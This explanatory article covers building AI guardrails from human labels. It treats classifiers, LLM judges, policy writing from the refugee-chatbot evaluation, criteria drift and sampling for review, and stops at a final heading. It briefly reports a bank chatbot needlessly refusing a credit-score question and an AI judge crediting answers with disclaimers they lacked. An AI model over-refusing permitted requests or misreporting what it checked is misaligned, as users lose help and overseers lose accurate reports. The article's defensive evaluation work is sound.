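# Building automated guardrails for generative AI from human review and human evaluation

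## What guardrails are and what human reviewers contribute

A guardrail is an automated check outside the main model of a generative AI application that allows, flags or blocks what goes in or comes out. The application might be a shop's support bot or a tutoring app, and its main model is usually a large language model (LLM), a system that writes text in reply to text. Guardrails can target unwanted behavior as well as dangerous content. For example, a shop may want to stop its bot from insulting customers or promising refunds that the shop does not give.

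People have to decide whether an answer is acceptable, because a computer cannot look this up. These people are called reviewers, or annotators in many research papers. A guardrail is useful only to the extent that it reproduces their decisions on messages that nobody has time to read. A reviewer's recorded decision on one item is a label, and the written rules that separate violating from acceptable content are the policy.

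### Where a guardrail sits

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot from the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), answers questions from official guidance and checks both the questions sent to its main model and the answers that come back. Two input filters check the questions. According to GDS's *DSIT*, the public record of how the service works, software first rejects any question containing text that matches the pattern of a phone number, email address or card number. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation, describes a second filter, in which an LLM passes or fails the question depending on whether it is a jailbreak, meaning wording designed to get a model past its restrictions. After the main model writes an answer, an output filter uses another LLM call to check it against a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. If the answer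 breaks rules 3 and 4, for example, the filter returns "True" with those two numbers, and the user never sees the answer.

An input filter can stop a request before the application spends anything on answering it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes running the filter either before the main model or alongside it. Running both at once reduces the delay but wastes computation on requests that the filter then stops. An output filter runs later and costs more, but it checks the model's answer, so it can catch a bad response to a harmless question. It can also flag good behaviour, such as a refusal, as OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation warns.

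Blocking is only one possible response to a hit. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the main model's prompt when a check detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, so that the model answers differently. Anthropic stops the response entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

Developers can also train the main model itself to refuse. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample outputs and training shifts the model towards the kind they rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, treats such training as a first line of defence and external checks as a second. Both depend on human judgement. Training builds that judgement into the model's own parameters, which a company that rents the model usually cannot change, whereas a guardrail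 is a separate part that the company can measure, adjust or replace. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recommends external guardrails as a supplement to training for this reason. However, guardrails require extra computing, and attackers can get past some filters.

GDS does no training of its own, so its team had to choose between better instructions and a guardrail. Red teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its faults, had drawn out problem answers that the developers did not believe they could prevent by rewriting the main model's instructions. The developers built the output filter for this reason, according to their decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024).

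### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that blocks exact matches, which a shop could use to keep competitors' names out of its bot's replies. The GDS check for card numbers looks for 16 digits in a row. Fixed rules are fast, and anyone can see why one was triggered, but they check only the literal text. GDS writes that it can "safely conclude" that a 16-digit string is a credit or debit card number, which seems optimistic, since an order reference of the same length would also match. The rule would also miss a card number spelled out in words.

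A trained classifier gets its decision rule from labelled examples. Suppose reviewers mark 5,000 of a bot's replies as safe or unsafe. Engineers train a model on those labels until its scores separate the two groups. The model then gives each new reply a score, say 0.83, and the guardrail flags the reply if the score is above a threshold, say 0.7. LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier for Singapore, and OpenAI's free moderation model are both trained classifiers. OpenAI's model returns an overall flag, as well as a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

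Many recent classifiers are themselves language models. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current ones have 1 to 9 billion parameters, which makes them small compared with a main model but still slow without a graphics processor. A classifier learns only the distinctions in its training data. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) identifies fixed categories and finite labelled datasets as the basic limit on such filters and notes gaps in their coverage of subtle harms and multilingual content.

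A policy-prompted judge is a language model that reads the policy alongside each item it judges. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) uses the example of an invented shop whose policy grants a half refund on orders 31 to 60 days old. A customer asks to return a shirt, and the bot replies that it cannot process a refund because the order falls within the last 60 days. A judge with the refund policy in its prompt can catch this error, but a word list or a general harm classifier would miss it because the reply is polite and contains no harmful words. OpenAI's judge scores every sentence of a reply 0 or 1 on each of factual accuracy, relevance and compliance with the policy.

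A judge is attractive because its policy can be changed without retraining. *LPG* (2026) argues that the rules needed in real deployments change faster than any retraining cycle, but it also found that guardrails that write out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower. *AdaGuard* (2026) tries to save some of that time with a judge that takes a list of policies and writes out reasoning only for those where it predicts a difficult decision. The paper tested this judge on synthetic policies, not ones from a live service. Judges may also be less accurate than trained classifiers. In its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers its own open model for this job, OpenAI expects a classifier trained on thousands of examples to outperform the model on the classifier's particular task.

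These forms overlap, and teams combine them. Llama Guard is a classifier trained by Meta, but it also reads a list of harm categories in its prompt. Anthropic uses both prompted and specially trained versions of Claude, along with a fixed check that compares uploaded images with the digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. GDS considered one LLM call per rule, a single call covering all the rules, and a trained model. It chose the single call, which was cheaper and quicker, had tested well, and could be finished before a live pilot. The team noted that, because it had dropped the trained model, it would have no evidence-based comparison of the two approaches.

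### What reviewers produce

Human review means people deciding on individual outputs of an application, before or after launch, as when a moderator works through a queue of flagged replies. Human evaluation is a planned study in which people score a set of outputs against stated criteria. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes both. Live monitoring sends possible safety and quality problems to people for review, while content designers and subject experts assess the chatbot's answers against a quality framework. The project's evaluation criteria include whether an answer sticks to the retrieved guidance, gets its facts right and leaves nothing out.

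Sources do not use the terms "review" and "evaluation" consistently. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* mentions a "manual review" of over 1,000 question-answer pairs, which sounds much more like an evaluation. OpenAI's developer guide uses "human review" more narrowly to mean a person approving a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, before the software carries it out.

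Human review and human evaluation produce different samples. A review queue holds items that a user or a filter has already flagged as suspicious, so it contains many failures but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. An evaluation on a random sample can estimate how common failures are, but it may include few or no rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 will contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

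Either activity can produce any of the records below, although scores come mostly from evaluations, and written reasons often come from review.

| What the reviewer records | Example | What it can feed |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Unsafe | Training labels for a classifier; the answer key for testing any guardrail |
| Category | Financial advice | Headings in the policy; a separate output and threshold for each category |
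| Severity | Level 3 of 4 | The choice between flagging and blocking |
| Score | 2 out of 5 for accuracy | Labels, once the team picks a pass mark; comparison between versions |
| Written reason | "Refuses a refund that the policy allows" | Clearer policy wording; worked examples in a judge's prompt |
| Corrected answer | The same reply with the right refund | Reference answers for accuracy checks; contrasting examples in a prompt |

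The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide grades spam by severity. An unsolicited advert is rated at a middle level, while a message that asks for the reader's password is rated at the top level and also escalated. Commercial filters now use severity levels too. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the company's older service, which gave a yes or no for each type of content, with a newer one that has several severity levels. According to Microsoft, customers can set the severity threshold for each category and train filters for their own categories by supplying examples.

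A team can choose to use human judgements for only some purposes. GDS keeps some user questions paired with an "ideal answer" and others with the correct category. It uses both sets only to test and improve the chatbot, never to train a model.

Detailed labels are much easier to collect at the start than to add later. A team can always collapse categories and severities into safe and unsafe, but if it recorded only safe and unsafe, it has to send every item back to reviewers before it can train a classifier to tell harassment from bad medical advice.

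### Measuring a guardrail against labels

To test a guardrail, a team runs it on items that reviewers have already labelled and counts how often its results match the labels. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* takes a file that marks, for each item, whether each guardrail under test should trigger (true or false). For instance, a message containing an email address should trigger the personal-data check but not the harmful-content check.

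Suppose reviewers label 1,000 responses and find that 50 violate the policy. The guardrail flags 60 responses, 40 of which are real violations.

| | Guardrail flags | Guardrail allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, here 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of violating items that the guardrail flags, 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, 20 ÷ 950, or 2.1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.667 × 0.8 ÷ (0.667 + 0.8), or 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A guardrail that flagged all 1,000 responses would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. Its F1 would be under 0.10, while the ordinary average of the two would be 0.53.

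Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when violations are rare. This guardrail is right 97% of the time, but a guardrail that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. The 20 acceptable responses it wrongly flags are only 2.1% of all acceptable responses, but they are a third of the flagged responses a moderator would have to read. If only 5 responses in 1,000 violated the policy, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the guardrail would flag about 4 violations and 21 acceptable responses, and precision would drop to 16%.

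F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but few applications value them equally. In July 2024, GDS was preparing a live pilot and planned to watch false positives most closely, because they would block good answers. It accepted that some bad answers would get through while the pilot was closed to the public. An open service for teenagers might well prefer to block some good answers so that fewer bad ones get through.

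A guardrail's false positive rate also depends on the test set. Mozilla.ai, a software company, measured *PolyGuard*, a trained classifier that covers 17 languages, and reports a false positive rate of 1.6% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On OR-Bench, which tests for the same mistake with different requests, the rate was 73%. The company's page on *gpt-oss-safeguard* gives 10% and 44% for that model, so *PolyGuard* has the lower rate on XSTest and the higher rate on OR-Bench. For a team with its own application, the relevant rates are those measured on its own labelled traffic.

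### The order of work

A team starts by writing the policy, which gives reviewers a standard to apply. It then chooses items for the reviewers to label. Engineers set aside some of the labelled items as a held-out set, which nobody uses for building or tuning. They use the rest to build the guardrail, either as training data for a classifier or as examples in a judge's prompt. They set thresholds if the guardrail produces scores, then test it on the held-out set. People review the errors to work out whether the guardrail, the label or the policy was at fault, and the team revises whichever it was. The team often first revises the policy long before the test, when reviewers find a case that its writers hadn't considered.

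## Turning reviewers' findings into a written policy

A policy can start from a ready-made list of harms, such as hate speech or weapons instructions, but these lists miss failures specific to one application. A team finds those by reading the application's answers. It groups the failures, names each group and writes a rule for it, then adds examples of violating and acceptable answers that lie close to the line. One evaluation of chatbot answers for refugees and asylum seekers is a public example of much of this process. The recurring failures it found became guardrail policies in English and Farsi.

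### What the evaluators found

The Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small, three models current in 2025, on 120 pairs of scenarios about topics such as healthcare, asylum procedure, school enrolment and digital surveillance. Each pair contained the same question in English and in Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish Sorani or Pashto. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, eight of the organisation's linguists, who normally translate for asylum seekers, completed 655 evaluations in their native languages. Taraaz, a human rights research nonprofit, ran the project with them.

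The dataset's public description, Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), lists six criteria: actionability, factual accuracy, tone and empathy, non-discrimination, safety and privacy, and access to information, which covers refusals. The linguists scored the answers in each language and rated the disparity between the two.

All three models gave less accurate, less specific and less practical answers in the other languages than in English. The gaps in accuracy and tone were largest for Kurdish Sorani and Pashto, and a Kurdish linguist called some of the output "complete nonsense".

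Other failures had little to do with fluency. When a user asked about enrolling an undocumented child in school, the model advised contacting the local authorities, which could lead to detention and deportation. A Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. Another user described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, and said they could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. Every non-English answer listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list them and urged the user to get medical care.

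Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the same answers, some of which it had written. The linguists flagged disparities in tone and empathy in 241 cases, and the AI judge flagged them in 159. These totals don't show how many cases both flagged, so they can't be used to calculate the judge's recall. The linguists often chose "unsure" when rating fairness, but the judge never did. The judge was also clearly wrong about several answers, crediting them with safety disclaimers they did not contain.

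The licence limits the dataset to non-commercial research. A company can copy the method, but it has to collect its own failures.

### From failures to rules

For each failure, a reviewer should keep the user's message, the answer, the label and a written reason, which is often the first draft of a rule. Suppose a linguist writes "sends the user to people who may arrest them" beside both the embassy answer and the school answer. One answer is about asylum and the other is about education, but they can be grouped by their shared reason. A rule for that group could also catch the same mistake in an answer about hospitals.

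*From Evaluation to Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai post, lists three of MHRE's recurring failures: unsafe referrals, missing disclaimers and stereotyped assumptions. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an earlier Mozilla.ai post, gives sample rules from the resulting policies. The table pairs three of these rules with the failures they seem to address.

| Recurring failure | Sample rule, in short | What the rule leaves open |
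|---|---|---|
| Unsafe referrals | Answers must show awareness of real conditions for asylum seekers, including government hostility and the risk of detention | Which referrals are unsafe, and what counts as showing awareness |
| Missing disclaimers | Answers on medical, legal or mental health topics must clearly encourage the user to consult a professional | What to do when the user has said that they cannot see one |
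| Stereotyped assumptions | Answers must not imply that all refugees share a background, religion, region of origin or level of education | Wrong guesses about one particular user |

A reviewer could apply the disclaimer rule in seconds, but on its own it would pass an answer that listed herbs for chest pain and added "please consult a doctor" at the end. The rule on real conditions comes closer to describing the actual problem, but it leaves each reader to decide what "awareness" means.

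Mozilla.ai reached a similar view after trying the policies on three guardrails. It recommended that policies name specific risks, such as referrals to authorities or laws that may be out of date, and include examples of safe and unsafe answers. It left testing these changes to future work.

### A worked rule: referrals to an embassy

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* warns that advising someone who has fled their own government to contact their embassy may lead to their persecution, arrest or deportation. The advice looks harmless under a generic safety policy because it is polite, contains no dangerous content, and is correct for most people who lose a passport abroad.

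A hasty first draft of the rule might read, "Do not tell asylum seekers to contact their embassy." A few similar cases show its problems. An answer that only gives the embassy's phone number might pass, because it doesn't tell the user to do anything. An answer that warns the user to stay away from the embassy might fail, at least if the judge reacts to the word "embassy." "Their embassy" is also unclear if an Iranian in Turkey asks about a German visa. And some people seek asylum to escape a gang or a relative, so contacting their government may or may not be dangerous.

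The example entry below is written to deal with these cases. Nobody has tested it, and a real service would need an asylum lawyer to check it.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Rule | An answer violates this rule if it directs a user who fears their home government to that government's embassy, consulate or officials. Giving contact details counts as directing. Warning the user against contact does not, and neither does a referral to another country's embassy. |
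| Violating example | A user who fled after police arrested her at a protest asks how to replace a lost passport. The answer gives the address of her home country's embassy and suggests booking an appointment. |
| Acceptable example | The same user asks the same question. The answer advises her not to contact the embassy before speaking to a refugee lawyer, who can tell her which other documents the host country accepts. |
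| Escalation | If the user mentions asylum but not whom they fear, or says that an official has demanded a document only the embassy issues, hold the answer and send it to a reviewer with asylum expertise. Meanwhile, show the user contact details for legal aid that a person has checked. |

Both examples have the same user and question, and both answers mention the embassy. They differ only in the advice, so a reader or a model has to look at the advice to tell them apart. An example about bomb-making would be easier to write, but it wouldn't show where this line lies.

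In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) built a tool based on this kind of checking. A user marks an answer as wrong and writes down why. The tool generates three similar inputs, which the user labels to see whether the reason holds for them too. It then proposes a revised instruction and reruns every saved case. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot refuses a question about credit scores because the customer mentions a job application. The user explains that the chatbot should answer such questions whatever life event prompts them, and this reason becomes a general rule about credit scores.

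Sixteen people recruited through South Korean student mailing lists wrote moderation instructions for one website with the tool and for another with a plain editor, with up to ten minutes for each. They then labelled 20 real comments per site, and Lee and Kahng compared these labels with those a model gave when following each participant's instructions. The average F1 was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 with the editor. Nine participants included concrete examples in their instructions when they used the tool, compared with two when they used the editor.

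The plain editor lacked both the generated cases and the suggested wording, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. A simulation in the same paper comes closer to testing the written reasons and similar cases. It replaced the participants with fixed sets of rules. One revision raised accuracy from 0.403 to 0.502 with the full process, but only to 0.428 without the reasons and similar cases. Further rounds helped less and less, and accuracy peaked at 0.591 after seven. Reasons and similar cases seem well worth collecting, but they did not produce a reliable policy by themselves.

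### Criteria drift

Reviewers often do not know exactly what they will accept until they have read a fair number of outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. Reviewers need criteria to grade outputs, but they revise those criteria as they grade.

Their study gave nine industry practitioners a prompt that made GPT-3.5 Turbo pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build automated checks for the results with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, generates several possible checks for each one, and keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

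Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, started by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether a ban on hashtags also ruled out "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike". One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

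In the hashtag case, the person seems to have worked out what they already meant. The proper-noun case is more worrying, because the standard moved towards what the model produced. That does little harm with tweets, but with a safety policy, reviewers who have read 50 embassy referrals could start to regard them as normal. A team should write down why it changed a rule, so that others can tell whether it clarified the standard or lowered it.

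The study had nine volunteers, one short task and no comparison group, so it cannot show how often criteria drift. Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria ever settle completely, since the criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, but a 40-minute session is too short to test this.

Later work accepts that the problem exists and adds complications. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that discovering criteria from outputs is not enough, because the finished rules must together cover every input, including edge cases. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers started with criteria but still confused and reinterpreted them over two rounds, growing more familiar with them without necessarily becoming more accurate.

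It is unwise to fix a policy before anyone has read outputs, or to let it change unnoticed during labelling. A workable compromise is to have reviewers grade a pilot batch, revise the policy with them, and then freeze a numbered version for the main round. One participant in Shankar's study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first, but that number is untested, and a policy with many categories would surely need more.

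If a later case forces a change to the policy, the team should issue a new version and relabel the earlier items the change affects. Otherwise the same kind of answer may be labeled "safe" in March and "unsafe" in May, and a classifier will train on contradictory labels. The pilot items also have to stay out of the held-out set, since the team wrote the rules to fit them. A new main model or a rewritten prompt is a good reason to run another pilot, because either can produce failures no reviewer has seen.

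Rewriting a rule does not guarantee that an LLM judge will follow the new version. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the grading criteria while keeping the answers the same. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict, but the judge tested reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts on answers from Gemma and 32.2% on answers from LLaMA. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Even so, a team should rerun its labelled cases after every revision and check whether the right verdicts changed.

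### Criteria that text alone cannot settle

A judge can check from the conversation alone whether an answer sends a frightened user to an embassy, but not whether the legal aid office it mentions exists. Mozilla.ai's guardrail test included a question from an Iranian in Milan asking how many days he had to appeal a rejected asylum claim. The models answered around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers were inconsistent. A guardrail that could not look up the deadline still described an answer as "clear, actionable, and factual".

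*RubricCraft* (2026) treats the information a judge sees as a source of grading error separate from the judge and its criteria. Before adopting a criterion, a team should therefore ask what evidence a judge would need to decide whether it has been met.

| Question about an answer | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Is it under 200 words? | A word count in code |
| Does it direct the user to an embassy? | The conversation and the answer |
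| Is the appeal deadline right? | Current law for that country and type of case |
| Does the legal aid office exist and take such cases? | A recent directory, or a call to the office |
| Can this user go there safely? | Facts about the user, and someone with local knowledge |

Human labels have the same weakness if reviewers do not look things up. MHRE's linguists had Google Search for checking organisations and laws, but Taraaz warns that they did not always complete the checks. An "accurate" label may therefore mean that a linguist confirmed the facts or only that they looked right. A separate field for the source and date of the check would remove the ambiguity. The AI judge had no search, so it scored factual accuracy without verifying the facts. For criteria like these, the policy should also allow a "cannot verify" verdict, so that a judge without evidence does not have to choose between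 pass and fail.

An obvious remedy is to give the judge a search tool. Mozilla.ai demonstrated such a judge in June 2026 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Montreal. Thirty-five participants chose scenarios and policies, then compared judges with and without tools on the same responses. The two versions agreed on 90% of verdicts. When a judge did use its tools, the result could improve or worsen. Confirming the claims in one asylum answer raised its score, and finding an error in another response lowered the verdict from pass to borderline.

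The tools mattered more for some models than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on every run and averaged 4.1 tool calls. GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2, so it worked from the text alone in at least four runs out of five. Some of the 90% agreement may come from a judge that had tools but didn't use them.

Mozilla.ai's session cannot show that such tools improve accuracy, because the post about it reports no correct verdicts to score either version against. Out of 100 verdicts, 10 would have changed, which could have raised or lowered accuracy by up to 10 points, depending on how many of the changes were corrections. The 90 matching verdicts could include any number of shared errors. Participants also picked their own scenarios, and some of the changes may have had nothing to do with search, because a judge can change its verdict between two identical runs. The post opens by saying that the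 session "proved" such tools vital, but ends by saying that the team is still testing whether they make guardrails more reliable.

A proper test of a judge needs reference answers. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had four small models judge answers to general knowledge questions, with and without web search, and scored the verdicts against reference answers. Their system searches only when the judge is uncertain. If the judge is still uncertain after the search, the system gives no verdict and marks the item for human review. It kept the error rate among its verdicts at the chosen target and gave verdicts on substantially more answers than versions without this two-step process. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that tools often helped with long factual answers and code, but had mixed results in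 advanced maths.

Trivia questions usually have one stable answer that is easy to find, which is rarely true of asylum law. Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) provide a closer comparison in *CaseFacts*. They asked models whether everyday claims about US Supreme Court rulings were supported, refuted or overruled. GPT-4o did worse with unrestricted web search than without it, which they attribute to irrelevant and non-authoritative results. A team checking appeal deadlines might do better by limiting the search to official sources, but it would have to test this against deadlines confirmed by a lawyer.

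## Choosing which outputs reviewers label, before and after launch

Many violations are so rare that reviewers who read randomly chosen outputs would spend nearly all their time on acceptable ones. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that 0.04% of sampled prompts from OpenAI's users involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

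### Ways to pick a sample

Most alternatives to random sampling start with a rough filter, such as an existing moderation model, a prompted LLM or a list of keywords. The filter scores every output, and the team uses the scores to decide which outputs reviewers read. The reviewers still supply the labels, so the filter can be useful even if it is often wrong.

| Method | How the team picks outputs | Main strength | Main weakness |
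|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gives every output the same chance | Shows how common violations are | Finds few of them |
| Stratified | Splits outputs into groups, for example by score, and samples each group at its own rate | Finds more violations and can still show how common they are | Gives a rough estimate for any large group with few reviews |
| Highest-score | Takes the outputs with the highest scores | Finds the most violations per review | Finds nothing that the filter scores as safe |
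| Uncertainty-based | Takes outputs with scores near the borderline, often 0.5 | Gives a classifier difficult cases to learn from | Skips violations that the classifier confidently scores as safe |

Choi and colleagues used a form of stratified sampling to collect everyday conversations for their guardrail's training data. They split two public collections of real chats into harmful and benign pools using labels from OpenAI's moderation model, then drew from both pools.

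### A worked example

Suppose an application has produced 100,000 outputs, and 1,000 of them violate the policy, although the team doesn't know this yet. A rough filter puts 5,000 outputs in a top group, which contains 800 of the violations. The other 200 are among the remaining 95,000. The team can review 2,000 outputs.

| How the team spends its 2,000 reviews | Violations found, on average | Of these, violations outside the top group |
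|---|---|---|
| All at random | 20 | 4 |
| 1,000 from each group | 162 | 2 |
| All from the top group | 320 | 0 |

Splitting the sample evenly between outputs the filter flagged and outputs it passed finds eight times as many violations as random sampling. However, it finds fewer of the violations that the filter missed, because only 1,000 of the 2,000 sampled outputs come from the larger group, the outputs the filter passed. A random sample would take about 1,900 from that group.

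The even split also makes violations look far more common than they are. Suppose reviewers find 160 violations among the 1,000 outputs they read from the top group and 2 among the 1,000 they read from the other group. That is 8.1% of the outputs they read, when the true rate is 1%. To correct this, the team weights each label by the number of outputs it stands for. Each label from the top group counts 5 times because the group has 5,000 outputs, and each label from the other group counts 95 times because that group has 95,000. The estimate is then 160 × 5 + 2 × 95 = 990 violations in 100,000 outputs, or 0.99%.

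Most of the uncertainty comes from those 2 violations. If reviewers had found none in the larger group, as would happen in about one sample in eight, the estimate would have been 800. If they had found five, it would have been 1,275. The 95% confidence interval for the larger group runs from about 23 to 685 violations, while the interval for the top group is only about 700 to 900. The filter's estimated recall is 800 ÷ 990, or 81%, but the uncertainty in the larger group alone means it could be from about 54% to 97%.

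Even so, the weighted total is more reliable than an estimate from random sampling. Its standard error, or typical distance from the true total, is about 150 violations, compared with about 220 for 2,000 random reviews.

A few labelling mistakes could ruin the estimate, though. Wrongly marking two acceptable outputs in the larger group as violating would double the estimate for that group. It is worth having a second person check every violation found there.

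*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses the same idea to measure harmful posts rather than chatbot answers. The system gives each post its own chance of selection instead of using two groups. That chance is proportional to the post's views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps posts with very low scores in the draw. Of two posts with equal views, the one half as likely to be sampled counts twice as much in the estimate. An LLM then labels the sample, and people check a random part of it. Over a year of daily use, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

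Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that using the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring it. But raising the score to the fourth power, which favours high-scoring posts much more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. This happens because a low-scoring violation then almost never enters the sample, but has a very large weight when it does.

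### Active learning

In active learning, a team trains a classifier on the labels it has, uses that classifier to choose the next outputs for review, and retrains it on the new labels. OpenAI built its 2022 moderation model this way. In each round, the team scored a large random batch of production traffic and sent reviewers three kinds of samples: random ones, ones that scored above a threshold for some category, and ones with scores closest to 0.5.

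Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling by training a classifier with each. Both classifiers started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the researchers scored 500,000 production samples and added about 2,000 of them to each training set. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many undesired samples, depending on the category, and improved the classifier more in every category.

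Hateful threats had the largest gain, from 0.03% to 0.67% of samples, but that is still only about 13 in 2,000. The test doesn't show which of the three sources helped most. Picking high-scoring samples would raise the share of violations on its own, so the 40% figure is weak evidence that picking samples near 0.5 helps.

With either approach, reviewers can still end up labelling 50 versions of the same spam message. Diversity sampling reduces this repetition by grouping similar outputs and choosing from different groups. A team can combine it with uncertainty-based sampling by reviewing the outputs in each group that the classifier is least certain about. Markov and colleagues did not try diversity sampling because of the computing it would have required.

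Before launch, a team has no live traffic to choose from, so it may have to start with public prompts. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA built its Aegis dataset by taking prompts from Anthropic's public data on harmlessness and generating responses to them, aiming to balance safe and unsafe examples. The types of harm were still unbalanced, with 2,979 labels for criminal planning or confessions but only 91 for threats and 66 for sexual content involving minors. For the next version of the dataset, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) drew on a wider range of public sources, including collections of jailbreaks.

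Public prompts are a poor substitute for an application's own traffic. Markov and colleagues tested a classifier trained on public and synthetic examples on OpenAI's production traffic. For self-harm, its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621. A team should therefore start labelling outputs from its own application as soon as it has a pilot.

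More recent work casts doubt on the more elaborate selection methods. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tested four methods of choosing which comments to label, two based on uncertainty and two on diversity, and none reliably beat random sampling. Each method started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 per round until it had 530.

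This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because the two pools differed greatly. An LLM had already cut the TikTok collection from 277,902 comments to 25,974 about immigration, and GPT-5.2 labelled about 22% of those as hostile. Random sampling from such a pool finds plenty of violations, and Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to unfiltered pools. For most teams, the first priority is probably a decent rough filter, and any more complicated method should beat random sampling from the filtered pool before they adopt it.

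Any such filter may discard violations. The researchers checked 500 of the discarded comments with GPT-5.2, which found no references to immigration. But zero in 500 is compatible with a rate of about 0.6%, which would mean roughly 1,500 immigration comments among the 251,928 discarded. GPT-5.2 might also miss the same comments as the first LLM, and the researchers suggest adding a human check.

The study also found that reviewing only low-confidence outputs misses some of a classifier's errors. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.90. For classifiers trained on LLM labels, the range was 11% to 39%. A team that trains on LLM labels will therefore find a smaller share of its classifier's errors by reviewing only uncertain cases.

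### When reviewers see only flagged outputs

After launch, the easiest outputs to review are the ones the guardrail has flagged. Suppose the filter in the worked example becomes the guardrail and blocks its top group. Reviewers read all 5,000 blocked outputs, find 800 violations and calculate a precision of 16%. They cannot calculate recall, because they never see the 200 violations that the guardrail missed. If they counted only the violations they found, they would wrongly put recall at 100%.

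Retraining on these labels can help the next version allow more of the 4,200 acceptable outputs that the first version blocked, but it does not correct the first version's misses, because the labels include no examples of them. If engineers also assume that every allowed output was safe, they add the 200 missed violations to the training data labeled as safe. For example, a guardrail that misses polite referrals to a dangerous embassy would be retrained on data in which such referrals are either absent or marked as safe.

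Trends are also hard to interpret. If reviewers confirm fewer violations this month, the application may have improved, or the guardrail may be missing more of them.

The remedy is to keep sending reviewers a small random sample of allowed outputs. If the application in the example produced 100,000 outputs a week, reviewing 1,000 allowed ones would find about two missed violations each week. After ten weeks, reviewers would have found about 21, and the 95% interval for missed violations per week would narrow from 23–685 to about 125–305. These figures assume that the guardrail, the policy and the traffic stay much the same. A smaller team could review fewer outputs and accept a wider interval. Finding no violations in 300 allowed outputs rules out only rates above about 1%.

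Reviewers also need a way to record harms that the policy doesn't cover. Annotators for the first Aegis dataset could choose "Other" and describe the problem in their own words, and Ghosh and colleagues identified nine further categories from those descriptions.

### User complaints and appeals

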